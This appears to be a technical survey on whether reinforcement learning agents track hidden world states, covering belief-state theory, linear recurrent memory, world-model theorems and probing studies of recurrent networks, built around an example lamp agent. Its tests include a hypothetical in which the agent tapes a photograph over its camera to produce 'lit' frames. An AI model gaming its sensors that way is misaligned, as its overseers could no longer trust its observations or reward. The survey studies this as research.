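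An agent's summary of its history need not be exact. Subramanian and colleagues call a summary an approximate information state if it can be used to predict the expected reward to within ε and the probabilities of its own next value to within δ, by a chosen measure of distance. They also prove a limit on how much reward an agent can lose because of these errors. Suppose an agent runs for ten steps and gets a reward of 1 for each step that a lamp is lit. Let ε be 0.01, and let the predicted probabilities of the next summary differ from the true ones by at most 0.01 in total. Over the ten steps, errors in reward add up to at most 0.1 and errors in prediction to at most 0.225. The agent's policy can lose at most twice the sum of these, or 0.65 out of a possible 10.

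### Tracking beliefs with a linear memory

An agent can also track exact beliefs with a simpler memory update than Bayes' rule suggests. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) studies linear recurrent networks, which update their memory by multiplying it by a matrix and adding a term computed from the latest input. These networks train faster than other recurrent networks. They also do well on tasks with hidden state, which is puzzling at first because the belief update is not linear.

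Zhao and colleagues work with logits, the logarithms of the beliefs before rescaling. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum gives back the probabilities. If w is the vector of logits, T the matrix of transition probabilities and e(o) the vector of probabilities that each state gives to observation o, the update is

w′ = log(T exp(w)) + log e(o)

On this scale, new evidence is simply added. The first term is the obstacle, because T usually mixes the probabilities of several states before the logarithm applies. If every state instead has exactly one successor and one predecessor, T only reorders the entries. The logarithm and the exponential then cancel, leaving

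w′ = Tw + log e(o)

which is linear. For a lamp that never changes, this is the earlier calculation in another form: multiplying the odds by nine for each "lit" frame means adding log 9, or about 2.2, to the log odds.

The result also holds in environments with actions if each action only reorders the states, although the network then needs a different matrix for each action. Without actions, the result covers all deterministic transitions, including those that merge states, if the network also receives the last few observations and the time step. In the T-maze, the side of the treasure never changes, so the network only has to keep a number unchanged to remember it.

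If transitions break such a rule with a small probability ε, a linear memory can no longer reproduce the beliefs exactly. Zhao and colleagues show that a linear memory that gradually discounts old evidence still identifies the true state, with a long-run error rate of order ε log(1/ε), and that exact Bayesian updating does no better than this order. They simulated a system with two states that normally switches state at every step, and a sensor that is right 90% of the time, like the lamp agent's camera. The errors shrank as ε did. At ε = 0.5 the next state is equally likely to be either one, so remembering the past doesn't help predict it.

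These proofs construct suitable weights but don't show that training finds them. Zhao and colleagues tested agents in a game on a ring of 12 positions, where the agents had to locate themselves from noisy beacons. Some agents had a memory built from the rules of the game, and others learned theirs. Agents with the exact belief built in earned the most. Agents with a learned linear memory of 256 units earned less than those agents, and also less than agents with a built-in linear memory of only 12 units. Still, as with the running count in the tiger problem, a network may represent beliefs without containing anything that resembles Bayes' rule.

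### Hidden relative to which model?

The discussion so far assumes a list of the environment's states, but the agent isn't given one. Subramanian and colleagues define information states for a black box with inputs and outputs. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, derive PSRs from a table of predictions without assuming hidden states, and show that PSRs can describe more systems than POMDPs. We therefore need a reason to say that a memory represents the lamp rather than some variable in another model that fits the observations equally well.

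Two different models of the lamp agent's frames can give the same probabilities for those frames, whatever the agent does. In the first, the lamp burns steadily and the camera misreads one frame in ten. In the second, the camera is perfect, but the lamp goes dark for one frame in ten when its switch is on and flashes for one frame in ten when the switch is off. The models differ on whether the lamp is lit during a stray "dark" frame, and so on whether an agent that ignores the frame has overlooked a failure.

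One reply is that some differences between models show only when the sensors or the dynamics change. If engineers install a perfect camera, the first model predicts that every frame will show "lit", and the second predicts the same flicker as before. If they add a second camera of the old kind, the first model predicts that the two cameras will err at different times, and the second predicts that they will show "dark" together. If an agent's memory and choices adjust to such changes as the first model predicts, then in that sense the agent has the first model and not the second. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) mentions an example from astronomy. Ptolemy's model predicted well what people saw from Earth, but it implied that the Moon was sometimes twice as close as at other times. Copernicus's model also gave accurate predictions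 for other vantage points.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. If the agent can install a new camera itself, the two models never agreed under every policy. If two models agree under every possible change of sensors and dynamics, the reply gives no reason to choose between them. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) suggests that a goal could be carried from one model to another by matching their states so that both make similar predictions about actions and sensory data. By that standard, "the lamp is lit" in the first model would correspond to "the switch is on" in the second. Also, an agent that trained with only one camera may have no consistent response to a new one, and then nothing about the agent favours either model. Philosophical theories of content, which concern what makes an internal state about one thing and not another, offer other grounds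 for choosing.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that models with the same predictions must sometimes share a hidden variable. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of two sets of observations, and each has a hidden variable that fully explains the connection between the sets. Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever model Bob uses, if and only if each set of observations determines hers by itself. The "only if" holds because Bob's variable could be a copy of either set.

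For the lamp agent, the two sets could be two batches of eleven frames, taken while the lamp's condition stays the same. A majority vote within a batch is wrong only about three times in 10,000, so either batch nearly determines the variable they share. The theorem has an approximate version that covers this case, so any model that explains the connection between the batches must contain that variable, at least approximately. The variable is the lamp in the first model and the switch in the second. The theorem doesn't determine which of the two it is, and finding out requires a new camera.

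What is hidden also depends on the observer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of Neptune, which most scientists could not observe but Johann Galle could with a telescope. Even two observers with the same view may differ in how well they guess what they cannot see. The paper adds that a training objective cannot depend directly on anything hidden from the developers. If they see only the camera's frames, they cannot directly reward the agent for the lamp being lit. They also cannot check whether the agent represents the lamp correctly, which is why most experiments use simulations, where researchers know the true state.

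### Six tests

With the true state known, researchers can apply six tests to an agent's memory.

1. A probe can decode the state. A T-maze agent passes if a probe can read the treasure's side from its memory halfway down the corridor, in runs that played no part in training the probe. An agent that ignores the cue and always turns up fails, because the probe can only guess. The probe has to be simple, or it might work out the state for itself from a stored copy of the observations. For a transformer, it also matters where researchers look, since the side may be readable at the first position and at the junction but nowhere in between.

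2. Training put the information there. Even random weights can preserve an echo of the first observation, so researchers apply the same probe to an untrained network. If the probe reads the side equally well from both, the trained network fails. Lambrechts and colleagues found a pattern that points to a pass. When they added random variables with no bearing on the reward, information about these in the memory fell during training, while information about the relevant variables rose. An architecture that merely retained its input would not produce that difference.

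3. The memory updates correctly on new evidence. After two "lit" frames and a "dark" one, a probe should still read a probability of 0.9 that the lamp is lit. If it reads 0.1, the memory is only copying the latest frame. Teoh and colleagues point out that training a transformer to predict the next item in a sequence doesn't guarantee a compact state that updates in this way. They prove that the state must contain everything the past reveals about the future if it gives the right probabilities for the next item and, together with that item, determines the next state. One can then predict an item, update the state, predict another, and continue to the end of the sequence.

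4. The information drives action. In activation patching, researchers replace part of a network's activity with activity from another run. They can take the part that encodes the side from a run with the "down" cue and insert it into a run with the "up" cue. An agent that now turns down at the junction passes. An agent that still turns up fails, even if a probe reads "down" perfectly. This could happen if the network learned to store the side for a separate task, such as predicting observations, and its choice of action relies on something else.

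5. The memory separates the state of the world from the state of the sensor. In ordinary frames the lamp and the camera agree nine times out of ten, so a probe for one will mostly succeed at reading the other. Researchers need cases where the two come apart, such as after the agent tapes the photograph over the lens. If the agent passes, further "lit" frames leave the reading for the lamp unchanged. If they raise the reading, the memory has confused the lamp with its image.

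6. The agent's evaluation of outcomes depends on the state. Passing the fourth test does not establish this, because an agent that wants only "lit" frames also acts on information about the lamp. With the photograph glued to the lens, and once the agent has learned that it is there, researchers could patch the memory so that it records the lamp as out instead of lit. The agent passes if its estimate of how well things are going falls. If the estimate stays the same, the lamp mattered to the agent only as a source of frames.

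## Theorems about what a capable agent must know of its environment

All six tests require access to an agent's internals. A group of theorems instead shows what information an agent must have about its environment, given how well it performs. If such a theorem covered the lamp agent, researchers could learn what the agent knows about the lamp without a probe.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does for a room. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that the proof makes several strong assumptions and shows only that a regulator must have a deterministic policy if it makes its environment as predictable as possible. Such a policy always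 takes the same action in a given state, and Conant and Ashby count it as the model. But a policy that takes the same action in every state is also deterministic, and it contains no information about the environment.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers every good regulator, though it uses a different idea of a model. Suppose an agent can keep its environment in good condition indefinitely from some starting point. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can list the environment states that may accompany it while the environment stays in good condition, and treat that list as the agent's belief. The paper proves that these beliefs update consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading, the new list includes every environment state that the old list and the new reading leave possible.

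However, the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop does its job with only one internal state, so its list never changes, whereas a detective's list gets shorter as the evidence comes in. Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer chooses the interpretation, and that different observers may attribute different beliefs to the same system. Under their theorem, the lamp agent would therefore count as having beliefs about the lamp even if it had no more memory than a doorstop.

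### Finding a probability from a choice

Richens and colleagues assume more about the agent, namely that it is good at many goals, and get a stronger conclusion. Their environment has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state. Its policy is deterministic and goal-conditioned, meaning it takes a goal and the history as input and returns an action.

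The simplest goals are to reach certain states, or take certain actions in them, now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of simple goals that the agent must complete in order, and its depth, n, is the length of the list. A goal can also include several alternative sequences, and the agent succeeds if it completes any of them. In one example, a maintenance robot can either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

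The agent doesn't have to be perfect. A number δ, the regret bound, limits how far it may fall short. For every goal of depth n or less,

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success under the best policy)

With δ = 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible agent.

To see how the proof works, suppose the lamp is in plain view, and that pressing a worn igniter while the lamp is out lights it with probability 0.3. An analyst who doesn't know this number can find it by giving the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

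- press the igniter first, then make 100 tries at lighting the unlit lamp, of which at most k succeed;
- wait first, then make 100 tries, of which more than k succeed.

The agent can't influence how many tries succeed, so the only choice that matters is its first action, which commits it to "at most k" or "more than k" successes. If k is 10, "more than k" is almost sure to win, and if k is 60, "at most k" is. As the analyst raises k from 0 to 100, a good agent must switch from "more than k" to "at most k", and the best agent switches at the median number of successes. The chances near the median are as follows.

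| k | At most k successes | More than k successes |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.377 | 0.623 |
| 29 | 0.462 | 0.538 |
| 30 | 0.549 | 0.451 |
| 31 | 0.633 | 0.367 |

The best agent first chooses "at most k" at k = 30, and dividing 30 by the 100 tries gives 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.1 must also switch at k = 30, because choosing "at most 29" would give it only 86% of the best available chance of success, and choosing "more than 30" only 82%. With δ = 0.5, the agent's first choice of "at most k" can vary, but it must still come between k = 28 and k = 32.

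Richens and colleagues prove a general limit on the error of the estimate P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each try adds two steps to the sequence, one for pressing the igniter while the lamp is out and one for the result. The first action adds one more step, so 100 tries make a goal of depth 201. For P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 201, the error is at most √(0.42 / 180), or about 0.048. The exact calculation above gives a better estimate because the general limit has to hold for every combination of P, n and δ.

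For any δ below 1, the maximum error shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the analyst can recover the probability even from an agent that performs far below the best possible level, provided it keeps to that δ on long enough goals. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If the igniter worked only once in 100 presses, the maximum error would be 0.0105, which is more than the probability itself. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome, the analyst can approximate all the transition probabilities, which is what Richens and colleagues mean when they write that the agent contains a world model.

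The result depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal about the next state without revealing anything about the transition probabilities. For example, if pressing the igniter and waiting had exactly the same effects, either action would be optimal for any such goal, however likely the lamp was to light, so the agent's choices would give no clue to that probability.

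They tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents first learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. With queries up to depth 600, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.155 for the agents with the least experience to 0.031 for those with the most. Every agent failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked. However, these agents planned with an explicit model learned from the random steps. The experiment shows that an analyst can recover such a model from an agent's choices alone, but not that an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one.

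In *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026), agents learned to control a simulated two-jointed arm by estimating the return from each action, without an explicit model. The agents had trained on only four goals, all about the position of the fingertip, but the researchers could extract an accurate model of the arm from their estimates. A policy trained inside the extracted model was close to optimal on three tasks. Agents that performed better also tended to contain more accurate models.

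Richens and Everitt proved a related theorem in 2024 about agents that adapt to changes in their environment rather than to new goals. An agent that copes well with a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model, which describes what causes what. Richens and colleagues point out that this takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals does. Suppose the state includes both the lamp and the camera's current frame. The transition probabilities alone generally don't determine whether the lamp's condition causes the frame or the frame causes the lamp's condition. An agent can achieve any goal in an unchanged environment without knowing which causes which, but it needs to know this to predict what happens when engineers replace the camera.

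### Agents that randomise or cannot see the state

The theorem about new goals covers only deterministic agents that fully observe their environment. Cifuentes (2026) removes both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

If the agent chooses its first action at random, the analyst looks at which of the two actions it is more likely to choose. This works only if δ is below one half. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k" succeeds half the time whatever k is, so the analyst learns nothing from its choices. Yet it always achieves at least half the best agent's chance of success, because that chance is at most 1.

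The estimates are also less precise. With P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and 100 tries, Cifuentes's limit on the error is about 0.074, compared with 0.048 for deterministic agents. In the table above, a randomising agent with δ = 0.1 may favour either option at k = 29 and k = 30, because the two chances are close enough there for a mixture to be good enough. Cifuentes compares the two kinds of agent to two kinds of test for whether a number is prime, where a fast randomised test relies on fairly simple facts about arithmetic and the corresponding deterministic test relies on deeper ones.

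More surprisingly, the result extends to partial observability, where the agent receives observations instead of states but the goals still refer to the real states. Cifuentes proves that the same limit on the error holds even if every state produces the same observation.

Suppose the camera sends only blank frames, and the agent has to choose between "at most k" and "more than k" successes in 100 tries. After its first action, it can press and wait at random. Eventually it will have pressed the igniter 100 times while the lamp was out, and each of those tries succeeds with probability 0.3. This is optimal even compared with an agent that has perfect sight, because the goal has no deadline and no agent can influence how the tries turn out. The agent therefore needs to know the probability only to choose its first action.

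Randomness can even help an agent that can't tell which state it is in. In another of Cifuentes's examples, two states look the same, and the agent must take one action in the first and a different action in the second to reach a third state. A deterministic agent that reacts only to its current observation takes the same action in both and never arrives, while an agent that chooses at random eventually arrives with probability 1.

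Cifuentes calls the result "somewhat counterintuitive" and qualifies it in several ways. One is that an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. The agent with the dead camera may light the lamp exactly 30 times, but it has no way to count them. If its goal is just to light the lamp at some point, it will succeed by pressing the igniter often enough, but it will never know when it succeeded.

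If the camera always sends a blank frame, any goal about frames is either certain to be met or impossible, whatever the agent does to the lamp. An agent can therefore be optimal at all such goals without any information about how the igniter works. Cifuentes leaves open which transition probabilities an analyst could recover from an agent that is good at goals about observations when the observations carry some information.

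Cifuentes also warns that a time penalty might make the result false. Random movement is optimal only because the agent can take as long as it likes. If each step carried a penalty, an agent that couldn't see the lamp would waste presses while the lamp was already lit, and it would have to weigh the chance of success against the time needed. Its first choice might then depend on much more than the one probability the analyst wants to find.

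An agent with a dead camera also can't learn from blank frames how often the igniter works. It would have to get that probability from its designers or from a training reward based on the lamp's real condition. The theorem assumes that the agent already makes good choices, so it doesn't need to explain where the information came from.

### Bets on observations

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, derives a result about memory under partial observability, using goals that refer only to observations. The agent bets on whether a certain event will occur in its future observations. A fixed series of actions follows, and the agent wins if its bet was right.

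Suppose the lamp never changes, and the camera is again right 90% of the time. Consider two histories, "lit, lit, dark" and "lit, dark, dark". Both end with the same frame, but the belief that the lamp is lit is 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second. The chance that the next frame will be "lit" is therefore 0.82 after the first and 0.18 after the second. An agent that remembers which history it saw can win 82% of its bets on the next frame. An agent whose memory state is the same after both must bet the same way each time. If the two histories are equally common, it wins only half its bets, at least 39% fewer than it could have won.

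Nayebi's theorem generalises this to agents that may randomise and need only do well on average over such bets. If an agent's average loss is small enough, its memory must distinguish histories that call for opposite, confident predictions.

An analyst can recover less from the bets. A single yes-or-no bet shows only which outcome the agent considers more likely, so the agent behaves the same way whether it puts the chance of a "lit" frame at 0.6 or 0.9. To get the probability itself, Nayebi lets the agent choose between a bet on the frame and a lottery with a known chance of winning. As the analyst raises that chance, the agent eventually switches to the lottery, and the switch reveals the probability it assigns to the frame. With ten different lotteries and an average loss of 0.5%, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most about 0.11 by Nayebi's formula.

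Nayebi also explains why these bets don't, in general, reveal the transition probabilities of the hidden states. Despite appearances, this is consistent with Cifuentes's result, because the two concern different goals. Cifuentes's agent has to succeed at goals about the lamp itself, so its choices depend on how the lamp behaves. Nayebi's agent bets only on frames, and different hidden processes can produce the same frames, as with the steady and flickering lamps earlier. No bet on those frames can show which of the two the agent has in memory, or whether its memory favours either.

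### From the theorems to a trained agent

An agent that knows how often the igniter works may not know whether the lamp is lit now. Updating a belief state requires both transition probabilities and a memory of what the agent has observed. The theorems of Richens and colleagues and of Cifuentes concern only the probabilities. The agent with the dead camera makes its only informed choice at the start and then acts at random, so it can satisfy Cifuentes's theorem perfectly without remembering any observation. A probe of its memory would find nothing about whether the lamp is lit. An agent can also track a hidden state without knowing the probabilities, as in Subramanian and colleagues' example of a worn machine.

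Nayebi's result about memory is closer to what a world-state goal requires, but it applies only to distinctions that the bets test. If two histories lead to the same predictions about future frames, an agent can place every bet perfectly with a memory that merges them, even though a goal about the lamp might depend on the difference.

These theorems also assume that the agent is competent at many goals, but researchers trained the lamp agent on only one. If its network has no input for a goal, an analyst can't ask it to light the lamp at most 30 times in 100 tries. Richens and colleagues note that their proof doesn't need every goal of depth n, only about one for each value of k. But an analyst who wants the full model has to repeat this for every transition. Their test environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so with 100 tries per goal, the full model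 requires about 200,000 goals. Each goal is also complicated, because 100 tries can produce 2¹⁰⁰ different sequences of outcomes and the agent has to handle all of them.

Cifuentes shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. The analyst can offer a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the igniter works with probability 0.3, three failures in a row have a chance of 0.343 and four have a chance of 0.240. The best agent will therefore choose three failures over one success, but one success over four failures. These two choices place its probability of working between 0.276 and 0.318, and longer runs narrow the range.

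Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) doubt that any agent can be good at everything. *World Models in Pieces* proves that, for any δ below 1, an imperfect deterministic agent that reacts only to the current state does worse than δ allows on some long enough goal. The proof doesn't cover agents that remember earlier steps. Lu and colleagues suggest checking one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone. For P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and 100 tries, their bound on the error is about 0.032. An agent can then count as having an accurate model of the igniter even if it knows nothing about the rest of the building. But their algorithm takes the true probability as an input, so it can only check an agent's knowledge of an environment the analyst already understands.

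An agent trained on a single reward may need to know even less about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates how much information such an agent's policy contains about its environment, which need not be enough to reconstruct the whole environment. If the lamp agent always presses the igniter when the lamp seems to be out, an analyst can infer that pressing works better than waiting, but not that it works 30% of the time.

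"Contains" also has a special meaning in these theorems. An agent contains a model if an analyst could work the model out from the agent's answers to questions about enough goals. Suppose an agent stores a table with the right first action for each k from 0 to 100. The action is "wait" up to 29 and "press" from 30 on. The agent contains the probability 0.3 in this sense, although it doesn't store that number anywhere and can't use it for any other purpose. Richens and colleagues write that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. Levine (2026) similarly notes in *Math for AI Safety* that the 2024 theorem about causal models leaves open whether the agent represents the model internally.

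Richens and colleagues see advantages over probing, because their method needs no access to a network's activations and no probe, which might compute the information itself rather than find it in the network. They also warn that activation patching risks circular reasoning, since expecting an agent to adapt its behaviour sensibly to an edited representation comes close to assuming that it has a causal model. This objection seems too strong, because an agent without such a model may not adapt, so the experiment can give a negative result. They admit that their method can miss knowledge that a probe would find, for example if an agent has a good model but plans badly.

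The greatest obstacle to applying these theorems to the lamp agent is that its goal is in dispute. Richens and colleagues describe their result as the missing part of a set of three. Planning finds a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal from a policy and a model, and their own procedure finds a model from a policy and a goal. As Levine observes, behaviour alone can't reveal both the goal and the model, so the analyst has to supply one.

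They also describe a version for agents that may be wrong about the world. If an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. This could reveal that an agent doesn't know what tape on the lens does. But this version assumes that the agent has a model and pursues the goal the analyst gives it.

Cifuentes's theorem has the same limitation, which matters for the argument about whether agents without models can have goals about the world. The theorem shows what an agent must know if it reliably achieves goals about hidden states. It can't show that an agent has such goals, because the analyst chooses the goals and scores the agent by the real state of the lamp. If the analyst scored the same agent by its camera frames, the theorem would no longer apply, even if the agent behaved identically.

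## Recurrent networks trained on reward: what their memories contain

The theorems don't rule out that an agent trained on a single reward knows very little about its environment. To find out what such agents do know, researchers have trained recurrent networks in small simulated environments, where they can compute the correct belief and compare it with the network's memory. Most of these studies date from 2019 to 2023. A 2025 study repeats one of them on a wider range of tasks and revises some of the conclusions.

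### Memories that come to match beliefs

In 2022, Lambrechts and colleagues trained five kinds of recurrent network in the T-maze, four times each, to estimate the expected return from each action. The networks learned only from rewards. The researchers computed the correct beliefs separately and measured how closely the networks' memory states followed them during training.

They measured the mutual information between the memory and the belief, which is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero when the two are unrelated. In a corridor of length 50, the best policy visits 102 states equally often, so a memory that fully determined the belief would score log₂ 102, or about 6.67 bits.

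Mutual information between two long lists of numbers is hard to calculate directly, so Lambrechts and colleagues trained a second network, F, to estimate it. F receives pairs of a memory state m and a belief b. In some pairs both come from the same history, and in others they come from different histories. Training F raises the quantity

E_same[F(m, b)] − log E_mixed[exp F(m, b)]

This quantity increases as F gets better at distinguishing matching pairs from mixed ones. Apart from sampling error, the estimate cannot exceed the true mutual information.

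The estimate rose during training and reached about 6.5 bits for the best networks. Returns rose with it (correlation 0.82), and no network with an estimate below 5 bits reached the highest return. In a corridor of length 100, the best networks reached about 7.0 of a possible 7.66 bits.

A perfect policy needs to remember only one bit, the side of the treasure. The networks held far more, probably because they had to estimate returns. Delay makes the treasure worth less, so a correct estimate depends on the distance to the junction, and the network has to keep track of its position. Position alone accounts for log₂ 51, or about 5.67 bits. A memory that tracked position but lost the side could therefore pass the 5-bit mark, and the agent would still go the wrong way half the time. A memory estimated to hold 6.5 bits must also contain most of the information about the side.

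The second environment, Mountain Hike, has a continuous hidden state. The agent tries to reach the top of a mountain, and its only observation is a noisy reading of its altitude. In a harder version, it also doesn't know which direction it is facing at the start. Lambrechts and colleagues could not compute exact beliefs, so they approximated each belief by a sample of possible positions. In the harder version, returns rose sharply as the estimated mutual information between the agent's memory and the belief went from 2.5 to 4.5 bits.

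The measured information could have risen simply because a better policy produces different histories, in which the agent sees more of the maze. Lambrechts and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement while the agent took some or all of its actions at random. The information still rose during training, although it was lower when more of the actions were random. When all the actions are random, the histories are of the same kind at every stage of training, so in that case the increase must come from changes in the network.

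Networks that only predict reward and never act give a similar result. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) models two experiments on mice. In one, a mouse smells an odour and always receives a drop of liquid 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In the other, the drop fails to come in one trial out of ten. The hidden state is whether the drop is still coming or the mouse is already waiting for the next trial, and how much time has passed. Dividing time into steps of 0.2 seconds gives 25 hidden states.

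When a drop may not come, the probability that none is coming rises as time passes without one. Just after the odour, it is 0.1. If no drop has arrived by the time half of the delivered drops would have, it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.18. After the last possible moment, it is 1.

Hennig and colleagues trained 12 networks on each task to predict V, the expected future reward with later rewards counting for less. At every step, training adjusts the prediction to reduce the error

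δ = r + γV′ − V

where r is the reward that has just arrived and V′ is the prediction at the next step. They then fitted a linear probe, which predicts each of the 25 belief probabilities as a weighted sum of the activity of the network's 50 units. On new trials, the probe explained 61% of the variance in the beliefs on the first task and 67% on the second. For the same networks before training, the figures were 38% and 41%. Training had given the networks only a single number to predict at each step, yet it made their memories more informative about all 25 probabilities.

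The prediction errors also depended on the hidden state. If a drop always comes, a late one is less surprising, because the mouse has become more sure that it is about to arrive. If drops sometimes fail to come, a late one is more surprising, because the mouse has started to doubt that it will come. Earlier experiments found this reversal in the activity of dopamine neurons in mice. The trained networks' errors showed it too, and closely matched those of a model that computes beliefs explicitly.

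### What an untrained network already holds

The figures of 38% and 41% are high for untrained networks, but even random weights preserve traces of earlier inputs. If the network has enough units, a probe can find a weighted sum of their activity that matches almost any quantity that depends on recent inputs.

Hennig and colleagues explored this with networks whose recurrent weights were random and untrained. They adjusted only the overall strength of those weights, which controls how long the effects of an input last, and trained only the final weighted sum that predicts reward. With a suitable strength, these networks predicted reward nearly as well as fully trained ones, and probes could read both the beliefs and the true states from them. So although comparison with an ordinary untrained network suggests that training added much of this information, the result suggests that a network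 can carry it without training its recurrent weights.

The random networks differed from the trained ones in how long their activity took to settle. After a drop, the correct belief takes 10 steps to settle into its resting state, because that is the shortest gap between trials. After an odour that no drop follows, it takes about 15. Every trained network also took longer to settle after an odour than after a drop. The best of the random networks took around 200 steps after an odour and, on average, just as long after a drop.

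Training with missing drops also affected the timing. Every network trained without missing drops took longer to settle after an odour than any network trained with them. Of the measures Hennig and colleagues tried, only this kind of timing reliably separated trained networks from untrained ones.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues had met the same difficulty three years earlier in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). They studied meta-learning, in which a network faces a different task in each episode and has to identify it from experience. The weights do not change during an episode, so anything the network learns about the task has to go into its memory. In one task, the network chooses 20 times between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. An ideal player only has to remember four numbers, the wins and losses on each machine.

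Mikulik and colleagues compared trained networks with ideal players on four tasks of this kind and ten prediction tasks, and found that they behaved almost identically. To compare their internal workings, they trained one translator to turn the network's memory into the ideal player's record and another to do the reverse. A translation is good if the translated states change in step with the real ones and lead to equally good choices or predictions.

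The translation from memory to record worked well on all the tasks. With the slot machines, however, an untrained network's memory often matched the ideal player's record about as closely as a trained network's did. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the untrained network was in effect storing its whole input, and that a powerful translator could work out the wins and losses from that.

### More than a belief, or less

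The reverse translation, from the ideal player's record to the network's memory, sometimes failed. Mikulik and colleagues think the memories contained details that an ideal player would discard. When predicting tosses of a biased coin, for example, "heads, tails, heads" and "tails, heads, heads" give the same evidence about the bias, so an ideal predictor ends up in the same state after both. A trained network may end up in different states, because training doesn't reward it for merging them.

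*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this on a wider range of tasks, including the tiger problem and a version in which the tiger can move. It compared agents that learned from reward alone with agents whose recurrent part learned only by predicting the next observation and reward. In the second kind, a separate part learned to choose actions from the recurrent part's output.

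On most of the tasks, both kinds of agent earned close to the best possible return. The memories of the agents trained on reward alone were further from a compact belief state, mainly because the same correct belief could go with different memories. Kuo and colleagues also found that they could decode beliefs quite accurately from an untrained recurrent layer, and they conclude that decoding alone does not show that two representations are equivalent.

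On harder tasks, the difference affected performance. In a game with eleven slot machines, one of the first ten pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays at most 1, but the size of its payout reveals which machine pays 5. Agents trained on reward alone learned to try the eleventh machine first but did not use its information consistently, while agents trained on prediction played optimally. Kuo and colleagues also trained agents on a task with a moving tiger that the agents could hear correctly 70% of the time, then raised the accuracy to 80%. The agents trained on prediction scored −15.9 on average, and those trained on reward alone scored −25.6.

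A memory can contain a belief along with details the belief doesn't depend on. If the lamp agent remembers the order of its frames as well as how many more were "lit" than "dark", it still has the information to work out how likely the lamp is to be lit. Where both kinds of agent reach the best return, Kuo and colleagues' findings therefore don't count against the view that agents trained on reward represent hidden state. The findings do suggest that such agents may represent it in a form that works less well once conditions change.

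Memories can also seem to contain less than a belief. Hennig and colleagues trained networks of 2 to 100 units and found that 2 units were enough to predict reward accurately in the task with missing drops. Linear probes recovered beliefs much less well from the smallest networks than from larger ones, though the larger ones predicted reward little better. Hennig and colleagues conclude that a network can learn to predict reward without a belief-like representation, much as the idea of a value-only summary would suggest.

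A second possible explanation for the two-unit result is that the network may hold the information needed for the correct belief in a form that a linear probe cannot recover. In this task, the correct belief depends only on whether the last event was an odour or a drop and on how long ago it happened. Two numbers could record both facts and so determine all 25 probabilities. A linear probe would still fail, because weighted sums of two numbers cannot reproduce 25 probabilities that rise and fall one after another. The timing results fit this explanation, since trained networks of every size took longer to settle after an odour than after a drop. The format of a memory can also distort probe results in larger networks. The linear memory that Zhao and colleagues constructed stores logarithms of beliefs, from which a linear probe would recover probabilities imperfectly.

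Some agents seem to remember facts about their past observations. Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes*, trained simulated insects to find the source of a smell in changing wind. At each step, an agent senses the local strength of the smell and the wind relative to its body. Because the smell travels in separate puffs, the agent often senses nothing even when it is heading the right way. Recurrent networks found the source more often than networks that received only the last 2 to 12 observations, especially when the wind changed direction.

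The researchers analysed the five best agents, whose memories reflected the time since they last met the smell and the direction they were facing. A linear fit between memory and the average strength of the smell over about the last 0.3 seconds had an R² of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect fit. R² was 0.59 for how often the agent had met the smell over about the last two seconds.

The direction an agent is facing is a hidden state, because its sensors do not measure it. The other three quantities summarise what the agent has smelled, and it could use them to reach the source without estimating where the source is. For example, an agent that has smelled nothing for more than a second typically begins to spiral or weave, which helps it find the plume again. Singh and colleagues do not report a probe for the position of the source, so their results do not show whether the agents also estimate it.

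### Whether agents use what they remember

Finding information in an agent's memory does not show that the information affects what the agent does. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, looked for such an effect by comparing the behaviour of two trained agents. One kept its memory throughout a series of episodes. They erased the other's memory after each episode but told it, from the second episode on, which task it was facing.

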